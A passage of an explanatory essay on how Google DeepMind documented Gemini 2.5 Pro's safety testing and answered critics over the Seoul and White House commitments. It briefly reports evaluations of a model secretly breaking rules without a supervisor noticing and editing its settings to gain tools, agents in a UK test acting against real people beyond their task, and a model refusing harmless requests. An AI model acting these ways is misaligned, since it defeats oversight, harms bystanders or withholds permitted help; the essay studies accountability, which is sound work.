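# Google DeepMind's response to criticism of its safety documentation

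## What AI companies promised to publish, and how a response to criticism can be judged

Google DeepMind is the division of Google that builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind the company's chatbot and several of its other products. Like its main rivals, it publishes safety documents that describe what a model can do, which dangers the company tested for, and what the tests showed. Outsiders see little of the testing, so governments, researchers and customers depend heavily on these documents. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a document, and critics accused it of breaking promises to governments. Google denied this. Its safety reports have since become much fuller, and the question is how much of that change was a response to the critics.

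### The documents

The model card is the shortest kind of document. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. A typical card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), is nine pages long and covers the model's inputs and outputs, the products that include it, benchmark scores, intended uses, content safety and severe risks. For training data, known limitations and several other headings, it only refers the reader to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro.

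Readers can check little with such a card. Google reports the content safety results as changes from the preceding model, for example a shift of 0.10 percent on text safety. Readers can see from this that the new model behaves about as well as the old one, but not how often either produces harmful text.

OpenAI and Anthropic call their safety reports system cards, and these are usually longer than model cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of its 2025 models, is more than 120 pages long. It is mostly about safety testing and includes a section on third-party assessments. Journalists often use "system card" and "model card" interchangeably, so a document's name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains.

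Google spreads comparable material over several documents. Besides the model cards, it writes technical reports that describe capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance. It likens these reports to academic papers in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it planned one technical report per model family, to follow once the family was generally available. Since late 2025 it has also produced FSF reports, named after the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards.

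An FSF report gives readers much more to check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out, for each kind of severe risk, how someone might use the model to do harm, what level of ability would be dangerous, which tests the company ran and what the scores were. Readers can judge whether the scores support the company's verdict and compare scores across models. The external testers' work is harder to check, because Google summarises their findings and describes them as specialist independent groups but doesn't name them. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog about AI objected that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts of Google's account. The objection seems right, because readers have only Google's word for what anonymous testers found.

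### The framework, through one cyber test

Google DeepMind published the first version of the framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently on 17 April 2026. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and the combined risks of AI that speeds up AI research and AI that escapes human control. In each area, Google defines one or more critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The 2026 revision also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark significant but less than severe harm and so far exist in only some areas.

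A model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No single test measures that directly, so Google gives its models hacking challenges and draws conclusions from the results.

To test Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google used a set of 50 challenges developed with an outside partner and concentrated on the 12 hardest. Each of these isolates one difficult step of an attack, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw. The model could run commands and scripts and search the web. It got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them by a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts counted those two because they judged that the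 model could probably have solved them without it.

A score of eleven out of twelve put the model over the alert threshold, which is set a little below the CCL. Because Google tests at intervals, the threshold is meant to leave enough room that if a model stays under it, no successor should reach the CCL before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the cyber threshold, so Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, from scouting a network through a first break-in to a second one deeper inside. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and concluded, using their own judgment rather than a formula, that the model had not reached the CCL.

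Under the current framework, when a model crosses an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. The plan is usually to add safeguards, but if Google judges that the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

Google must do more once a model reaches the CCL itself. It must develop safeguards, test how well they hold, and write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model to users outside the company. The framework also recommends a standard for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It does not ban the release of a model that reaches the CCL. When judging the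 remaining risk, Google may also consider whether another developer's public model is equally capable and less well guarded, because releasing its own model would then add less danger.

The framework's section on disclosure concerns governments. Google aims to inform them if a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) poses a material risk that safeguards have not removed, but it sets no deadline for telling the public anything. Google could therefore follow the framework fully and still publish its results months after a launch.

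Google also writes the thresholds and can rewrite them. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model from August 2025, crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google revised the framework in September, and Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold under the new version. Google says the revised test is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, but the change means readers can't directly compare the two results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the 2026 revision, credits it with real improvements but still finds "limited external accountability".

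### What Google had promised, and to whom

Google had joined three sets of voluntary commitments by the time it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes them in order.

At a meeting the Biden administration held at the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to cover the model's safety evaluations (including tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the company could responsibly disclose them), its significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This list of contents is the most detailed in the three sets of commitments.

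The G7 followed in October 2023 with its Hiroshima code of conduct, which asks developers to report publicly on the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of their advanced systems. Google was among the companies that agreed to comply with it.

The third set of commitments dates from the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The UK government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at the summit, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* includes among the original signatories Google, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral AI, along with G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia. The signatories agreed, among other things, to publish frameworks for managing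 severe risks and to be open about how they apply them, with exceptions whose exact wording later became important. By the end of 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with a published framework.

No authority enforces the Seoul commitments. Even PauseAI, a campaign group that accuses Google of violating them, acknowledges this in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A company that breaks its commitments risks damage to its reputation and perhaps stricter laws. Public criticism is therefore the closest thing to an enforcement mechanism, which is one reason it matters whether criticism works.

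### Government testers and release labels

The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models. In Britain the obvious outsider is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The institute has relied on developers to grant access to unreleased models voluntarily. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed in 2023 to let the institute test models before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini.

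However, a missing government test may not be the developer's fault. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most of its testing only around the start of October.

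Google's release labels complicate matters further. A model may appear first as "experimental", then as a "preview", and finally reach "general availability". Google can open a model to everyone at either of the first two stages, although the labels suggest a trial among a few users. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free for anyone to use while it was experimental, and Google cited that label to explain why it had not yet published a model card. Some models never get past the first stage. Google's index of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote saying that the company released it "as an experimental model only".

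For this reason, the fairest measure of lateness ignores the labels. The documentation delay is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and the first publication of its safety test results. A restricted release does not start the count. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes how Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public in September 2026. The restriction gave Google time to finish the model's documentation before the public could use it.

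### Grades of response

A company is responsive to the extent that criticism causes it to change its statements, its practice or its binding promises. Some of these changes burden the company much more than others.

The easiest way for a company to respond to criticism is to answer it. Google did so in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate" and that a more detailed report would come later. An answer can contain useful information and is better than silence, but the company may still handle its next release exactly as it handled the last.

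Changing its practices demands more of a company. It might publish test results on the day it releases a model, report on risks it used to omit, or name its external testers. Outsiders can verify these changes from dates and documents, but they can't count on them to last, because the company could revert under pressure from a rival's launch without breaking any rule.

The most demanding response is for the company to commit itself to a rule. Google could write into its framework that it will not release any model to the public, under any label, until it has published the test results. This would bind Google less than a law would, because Google can amend its framework and says it expects to. But it would have to drop the rule publicly, and critics could hold it to a clearly worded commitment.

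A company does not have to move through these grades in order. It may deny every accusation and quietly do what the critics asked. There is good reason to expect this, because admitting a breach carries legal and political risks that publishing a longer report does not. A denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing will change.

Even if Google published more after being criticized, the criticism may not have been the cause. When Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also announced that a fuller technical report would follow, so the later report may have been a response to complaints or just part of the plan. New laws can force a company to publish more. More capable models can also lead to longer reports. Once Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of the hard cyber challenges, Google needed new tests, which take more pages to report. Criticism is a more likely cause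 when a change matches a specific complaint, follows soon after it, goes beyond what any law requires, and has no parallel at companies that didn't face the same criticism.

An intermediate company on this scale answers its critics and changes what it publishes at least partly because of them, but remains free to reverse those changes. Google would rank higher if it had bound itself to a publication deadline, or if it had made the specific changes critics wanted before any law or competitor pushed it to. It would rank lower if it had again released later models before publishing their test results, if the added pages had left the critics' main complaints unaddressed, or if the improvements had followed legal deadlines so closely that the deadlines alone could explain them.

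The evidence consists of the dated record of releases and statements, the wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety documents, the behaviour of other AI companies, the timing of new laws and of Google's own plans, and economic theory about what a company with many other businesses stands to lose. Outsiders can easily check the dates and texts, but they mostly have to infer Google's reasons.

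## The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the criticism of 2025

### A launch without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, with "Experimental" added to its name. Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called it the company's most intelligent model in the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*. He reported that it had gone straight to the top of LMArena, a leaderboard on which users vote between the answers of rival models. Google published no safety test results with the model.

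At first, only developers and subscribers to a paid plan could use the model. Four days later Google opened it to everyone. Google wrote on X that its team was "sprinting" and wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap" (Android Authority, 2025). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* lists the wider rollout among the month's highlights. According to TIME, the rollout reached hundreds of millions of free users.

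PauseAI dates free access for everyone to 25 March rather than 29 March. The difference hardly matters for the documentation delay, because any member of the public could get the model on 25 March by subscribing. The day counts below start from 25 March, and each would be four days shorter if counted from the free rollout on 29 March.

Google first explained the missing report on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller account, which TIME later summarised. She said that Google had already run safety tests but considered the model an experimental release, which the company makes in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model. She said it would publish a model card at the production launch.

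This policy would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand users, because a company that expects to change a model within weeks may prefer to document the version it will keep. But Google had given the model to all its users five days before Doshi spoke, so the release was no longer limited in any ordinary sense. And if Google had finished its tests, it could have published the results for the version people were using and updated them later, as it eventually did.

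Google soon announced a paid "public preview" of the model in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, with higher usage limits for developers, and kept the free experimental version available. It had still not published a model card, so developers could pay to build products on the model before they could read about its safety.

Reporters at Fortune had meanwhile asked whether Google had submitted the model to UK AISI or the US AI Safety Institute. In their article of 9 April, Nolan and Kahn reported that the spokesperson's statement described only internal tests and did not answer the question. Google might not have answered because neither institute had the model, because testing was still under way, or because it considered the arrangement confidential. Nobody outside Google could tell which, and the company said nothing more until late August.

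Two of the experts Nolan and Kahn interviewed attributed the missing report to competition. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, argued that companies unable to meet their own basic commitments must be releasing models too fast. He wanted legislators to write transparency rules that companies could not avoid.

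### The first model card

Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight. The card has a cover and seven numbered pages, so TIME's figure is right if the cover counts. Fortune's reporters probably left out the cover and the last page, which holds little more than a short list.

About two pages of the model card concern safety. Google DeepMind lists the kinds of test it ran: automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming (adversarial testing) by specialists and by software, and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the team that built the model. An internal council reviewed the findings and decided on the release. The card doesn't mention any tester from outside Google.

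The only scores come from five automated tests, and Google gives each as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It had released the Gemini 2.0 models in between, so readers could not see whether the new model was safer than the one it replaced. Google states that the scores leave out human evaluation and red teaming. Under known safety limitations, Google reports that the model is sometimes too cautious, refusing harmless requests or sounding "preachy".

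Even the five scores had changed by 9 May, after Google recalculated them with revised tests. Both columns of the table describe the same model, compared with the same version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Negative numbers in the first three rows mean fewer violations of Google's content rules, and positive numbers in the last two mean better behaviour.

| Automated test | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
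|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Safety across languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Image safety | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google DeepMind warned in the May version that its figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The revised tests may well be better, but for the same model, the reported improvement in image safety shrank by about four fifths and the reported improvement in text safety nearly doubled. A customer who relied on the April figures would have learned little about how the model behaved.

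On 17 April, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston found the documentation "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. He said it lacked key results, such as how the model responded when testers tried to trick it into giving instructions for biological weapons.

Bankston suggested that Google might still not have finished testing three weeks after the release, or might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. Doshi's account is closer to the second explanation, since she said the tests were done and the card would come later. Google also wrote in the April card that it ran its evaluations, including tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, "prior to release," which supports her account.

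However, the May version no longer has the words "prior to release". Google may have simply cut them in editing, since it revised the whole passage and extended the card to cover a second version of the model. But Google also says in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical capability level (CCL), and it gives no date for the severe-risk tests of Gemini 2.5 itself. Google may therefore have launched the model partly because of Gemini 2.0's results. Bankston's suspicion remains unproven, but Google could have dispelled it by publishing the test dates.

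He also objected to Google's plan to publish one full report per model family. Developers often train a model further for a special purpose such as coding or cybersecurity (fine-tuning), and the result can behave quite differently from the original. Under a strict reading of the plan, Google might never publish separate results for these versions.

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) summarises the objections of two other critics. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that the report contained so little information, and came so late, that it was impossible to check whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also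 just announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a report, and a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

According to Gülen, the experts also complained that Google did not mention its Frontier Safety Framework. The card dated 16 April does mention it, in one item of the list of tests. The complaint is still right in substance, because Google gave no results from any of those tests, including those for severe risks.

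Google rejected the wider accusation as "inaccurate" but did not dispute that the card was short. In the card, it had promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", in addition to the technical report for the finished model family.

### The update of 28 April

Google published the results on dangerous capabilities on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, when it replaced the model card with a 17-page version. The new card had a long section on severe risks that defined the critical capability levels (CCLs), described the tests and gave the scores. Google concluded that the model had not reached any CCL. However, the model had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks.

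According to the 9 May version, the model launched in March solved 4 of the 12 hardest cyber challenges. Google later reported that the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the same challenges. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might produce a model that reached the CCL, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

Readers of the first card could not have guessed this. For 34 days the public used a model that had reached one of Google's warning thresholds, or would have done so once tested, while the only safety limitations Google had published were preachiness and needless refusals. The delay probably exposed people to little extra danger, because Google sets the threshold well below the level at which it expects severe harm. It did more to hinder outside scrutiny, because researchers who wanted to probe the model's hacking skills and governments that wanted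 to prepare for its successor lost a month.

The update also included much that Google had left out of the first card. To test whether the model could deceive its overseers, for example, Google gave it tasks with a hidden aim, such as closing as many customer support tickets as possible by breaking the company's rules without a supervisor noticing. The model solved two of five such challenges. It also solved two of eleven that tested whether it understood its own situation well enough to change it, such as by editing a settings file to give itself more tools. Wildeford and Woodside had asked for results of this kind, and Google provided enough detail for specialists to criticise the method.

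Google disclosed far less about outside testing. It wrote that "third party external testers" had examined the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it named none of them and reported only its own evaluations. Google relied on these testers for chemistry and did not run its own open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks. Because it did not publish their findings, readers got some multiple-choice scores in chemistry but no expert judgment of how far the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

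The update came less than two weeks after the bad reviews, but Google had announced a report on dangerous capabilities before they appeared, on 16 April. The reviews could have led Google to publish the report sooner or make it longer, but they can't have prompted the plan. The questions and articles of early April might have. In the May version, Google no longer promises to publish such reports at regular intervals and says only that it may update model cards "from time-to-time".

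### Protest and questions in Parliament

The criticism became a campaign in the summer. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, called a demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London offices for 30 June and expected more than 100 people. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the protest as the group's biggest so far but gives no count. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, a local press report of 4 July, describes a mock trial outside the company's offices in King's Cross.

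Most of the protesters whom Loubser quotes talked about human extinction, job losses and the absence of regulation, but PauseAI's formal demands concerned only the publication of safety tests. PauseAI said openly that it was asking Google to keep its existing promises for now but ultimately wanted a moratorium, so meeting these demands would not have satisfied the group.

A spokesperson told Loubser that Google DeepMind continued to "evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed and would keep providing information that supports responsible use. The statement avoided the accusation, with no denial, no date and no mention of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was at most a vague acknowledgement that the company's reporting was open to change.

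On 24 June, a Member of Parliament asked the technology secretary in a written question whether he would talk to Google about its compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the official record, gives the 2 July answer from Feryal Clark, a minister in the department. She said that she expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in continuing discussions with all major developers. She also welcomed the attention to deceptive AI in Google's framework.

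A second question, asked on 2 July, was about Gemini 2.5 Pro by name and what assessment the secretary had made of Google's compliance. Clark gave the same answer word for word five days later, according to Parallel Parliament. The government neither accused Google nor cleared it. Clark's praise for the framework did not address the complaint, which was that Google had not told the public how it applied its safety rules to this model.

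The government could ask AI companies to share their safety tests, but it had no law to compel them. According to TIME, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the 2024 election, had promised during the campaign to "require" leading AI companies to share these tests. In February 2025, news outlets reported that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought to align itself with the Trump administration.

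### The letter to Demis Hassabis

On 29 August, 157 days after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), parliamentarians accuse the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and call the release a "troubling breach of trust". They argue that labelling the model experimental does not excuse the company, because a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it.

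TIME and Fortune both reported 60 signatories, but the published letter has 63. TIME saw the letter before publication, so the most likely explanation is that a few people signed late. The signatories include 14 members of the House of Commons and 22 of the House of Lords, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and two bishops. The other 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and have no vote at Westminster. The signatories came from more than ten parties.

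PauseAI's volunteers had gathered the signatures by emailing their representatives. The letter is therefore good evidence that an organised group could win respectable support for its complaint, but weaker evidence that dozens of legislators had each examined Google's conduct and reached the same conclusion. Joseph Miller, the branch's director, told TIME that other companies' lapses also worried the group, but that it had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

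The letter makes three demands, which PauseAI had already made in the same words at the June protest:

- Google should define "deployment" as most people would understand it: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed".
- It should publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent organisations that test the model, and give the exact dates of their work.

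These requests are all for standing rules rather than more information about the dangers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The definition would stop Google from postponing its duties by choosing a label. A timeline would let outsiders establish that a report is late without arguing over what Google had intended. Names and dates would show whether independent testers had seen a model early enough for their findings to affect its release.

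If Google had to publish everything on launch day, its safety staff might rush their tests or write up the easy results first. A fixed period of a few weeks after launch would avoid that, and the demand would allow it because it requires a deadline but doesn't specify when.

The letter is less fair in its account of what Google had published. It states that a minimal model card appeared "a month later", but the card came out after 22 days. It also omits the pages of test results on dangerous capabilities that Google added on 28 April. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background paper that accompanied the letter, mentions that update, but only for its vague reference to external testers. The letter was accurate about external testing, since none of the documents Google published up to June named the testers or said whether governments were involved,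 according to PauseAI.

TIME and Nolan's Fortune article, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), both wrongly date the Seoul summit to February 2024. It took place in May 2024, as Nolan and Kahn had reported in April. The shared mistake suggests that Fortune's article drew partly on TIME's, so the two are probably not fully independent accounts of the letter, although each outlet obtained its own statement from Google.

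### Google's answer, and when UK AISI got the model

Google denied the charge in both statements. It told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told Nolan that its testing and reporting were transparent.

A Google spokesperson then gave TIME information that the company had withheld since April, confirming that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March.

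UK AISI's late access makes the official denial look carefully worded. Google described the institute's checks as part of its "development process", which most readers would take to mean before release. That description can still be true if development continues after launch, as it did with the experimental version. But the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to release the model to the public in March. Whether that broke a promise depends on the wording of the Seoul commitments.

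Google did not say how long after 25 March UK AISI received the model, or when the private testers began. UK AISI's late access doesn't mean the private testers were also late, since a company can often bring in a contractor sooner than it can arrange access for a government.

By giving these names, Google partly met the letter's third demand, but only for one model and without dates. It gave them in reply to a journalist, more than four months after Fortune had first asked about government testing. Neither statement addressed the definition of deployment or the timeline.

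### After the letter

PauseAI UK's page for the letter shows no reply from Hassabis, and Google appears never to have publicly answered the demands one by one. Parliament seems not to have debated the letter either, though MPs kept asking about model testing in general. In October 2025 one asked about making pre-release tests compulsory, and the new minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that UK AISI works with developers voluntarily and evaluates models both before and after deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Testing after release was thus a normal part of the institute's work, and Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro was less unusual than the letter's supporters might have assumed.

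In December Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) states that the company has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The new agreement adds joint research, for example on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Google promises to share models, data and ideas for that research, but the announcement does not commit the company to give the institute any model before release.

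Isaac and Larter name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Google's models, including Gemini 3. Google had given TIME the same three names in August, but this time it published them on its own website without a reporter asking, which is a small step towards what the letter called for. It still gave no dates, and readers of the Gemini 3 Pro safety report would have to find the blog post to learn who the anonymous testers might be.

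The government has not provided the missing information. In January 2026 an MP asked whether other companies had given UK AISI the kind of early access that, according to the question, Google had provided for Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's answer that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He neither confirmed nor denied the claim about Gemini 3. As long as ministers keep to this policy, the public will usually learn about government testing only when the institute publishes results or a company discloses it.

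### What the dates can establish

Google named three of its testers when TIME asked, so a permanent duty of confidentiality can't be the reason it had kept them anonymous. It also published the first model card while the model was still a preview, which contradicts a strict reading of Doshi's explanation, that Google was waiting for general availability before publishing anything.

It is much harder to tell from the record what made Google act. Criticism of the company was nearly constant from 3 April onwards, so almost anything it published would have come soon after a complaint. Only internal plans or drafts could show what Google would have released without the criticism, and it has not made those public.

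Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a problematic test case, because critics campaigned over it precisely because its documentation was unusually late and thin. The next release is likely to look better even if the company has changed nothing, since the same bad luck and timing are unlikely to recur. A single improvement would therefore be weak evidence of change. Google would provide stronger evidence by publishing full results on launch day for several models in a row, including some that it released in a hurry to match a competitor.

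## Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

Google and its critics mostly agree on what the company published and when, but they disagree about what it had promised. The answer depends on the wording of two short documents. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which companies signed for the summit, has a preamble and eight numbered commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Google had accepted ten months earlier, contains eight more. Five promises in these documents are relevant to the dispute.

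| Promise | Key wording | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, commitment I | Assess risks, "including before deploying that model or system" | Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, preamble | "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses | None |
| Seoul, commitment VII | "Provide public transparency on the implementation" of commitments I to VI | Not if this would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, out of proportion to the benefit to society |
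| Seoul, commitment VIII | "Explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks | None |
| White House, commitment 6 | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | Only for models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" |

None of the five includes a deadline for publishing anything.

### A promise to report, with no date

Google's best defence is that the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models. The signatories could have set one, as they did for their safety frameworks, which they had to publish by the next summit, in France in early 2025. On this reading, Google kept its promise when it published its test results in April 2025.

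The British hosts described the agreement in terms that help Google. The UK government's press release from the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety" in what the companies had agreed to. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke of transparency about their "plans to develop safe AI". A company can be open about its approach and plans by publishing a framework, as Google had done a few days before the summit, without reporting on a particular model by a set date.

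The Seoul commitments set no deadline, but Google would not keep its word by publishing its report ten years late. Similarly, a food company that promised to list allergens would break its promise if it listed them three weeks after the product went on sale. When a contract sets no date, courts commonly expect performance within a reasonable time. The Seoul commitments aren't a contract, but the same idea applies, and what is reasonable depends on what the reports are for.

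The White House text is fairly clear about that. Under commitment 6, companies accept that people should know what the AI systems "they use or interact with" can and cannot do. People can only learn this from a report if they can read it while they are using the model, and no report was available for the first 22 days. In the introduction, the Biden administration wrote that companies must make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and it counted publishing the results of safety tests as part of that duty. The introduction isn't one of the commitments, so it doesn't create a deadline, but it shows how the government that obtained the promise understood it.

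Google has few other grounds for claiming exemption from the White House promise. The promise applies only to models beyond the industry frontier, but Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model, and Nolan and Kahn judged that the promise almost certainly covered it. The Trump administration had by then rescinded a Biden-era executive order on AI, but that didn't cancel the commitments, which the companies had made voluntarily and intended to keep until regulations on the same issues came into force.

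The first model card was also not the report Google had promised, because it lacked the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which reports under commitment 6 should cover. Google published those results only on 28 April, so the relevant delay is 34 days rather than 22. Since Google did publish them and had no deadline, the delay went against the intent of the White House promise but did not break its terms.

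The Seoul promises on reporting are looser. TIME summarised them as a pledge to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments, but that merges two separate passages and makes the promise sound firmer than it is. The words "publicly report" come from the preamble and cover only capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Google's launch announcement included benchmark results and already covered some of this.

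Commitment VII covers risk assessments only indirectly. It requires companies to be open about how they carry out the first six commitments, and the second of these requires them to monitor how close a model comes to a dangerous threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close enough to trigger Google's own warning for cyber attacks. The public should surely learn this kind of fact under commitment VII, but Google could say that it did disclose it, a month later.

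Google did not use either exception to explain the delay, and it would have struggled to, because it soon published the information anyway. Even when an exception applies, companies should share the details with trusted parties such as their home government, "as appropriate". What that sharing involves was unsettled well before the dispute. Two months before the launch, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discussed the question for the stages before a model is finished.

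Whether Google's delay broke commitment VII is open to interpretation. In equally good faith, readers could take the commitment as a promise that a company will explain its methods, with no deadline for reporting on each model, or as a promise of timely results.

### Whether an "experimental" model is deployed

Google explained the delay by saying the model was still experimental. That status makes no difference to most of the promises. The White House promise applies to public releases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was plainly one. Commitments VII and VIII don't mention deployment. The experimental status does matter for commitment I, which requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it.

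The deployment date matters most for the tests by UK AISI, which received the model only after 25 March. If Google deployed the model that day, the institute received it too late to test it before deployment, but it may have had time if deployment began only when Google declared the model generally available.

The signatories defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy". Software companies routinely distinguish test versions from production versions, and a model in a small, supervised trial could reasonably count as undeployed.

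Commitment I is a better guide than industry habit to what the signatories meant by deployment. Under it, companies should consider a model's "foreseeable use and misuse" when assessing risks, and misuse becomes possible as soon as outsiders can use the model. Someone planning a cyber attack gets the same help from the model whatever its label. Companies assess risks before deployment so that they can find problems while they can still withhold the model from the public. Google gave up that chance when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March. It then sold preview access to developers before publishing a model card, and most people would consider a product on sale to be deployed.

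Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, made a similar point to TIME. He imagined a car manufacturer inviting the public to try a new vehicle and send feedback when the brakes failed. A faulty car is more dangerous than a faulty chatbot, but the comparison works for the narrow question of labels, because calling the car a prototype would not make it safer.

"Experimental" can therefore mean "not deployed" when a company restricts access, but not when anyone can use the model. The parliamentarians were right about this. However, it helps their case less than PauseAI UK seems to have assumed when it made the definition of deployment the letter's first demand, because most of the promises would have bound Google under either definition.

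### Testing before release

Under commitment I, the critics charge that Google may not have assessed the risks properly before launch and that it did not take outside evaluations into account.

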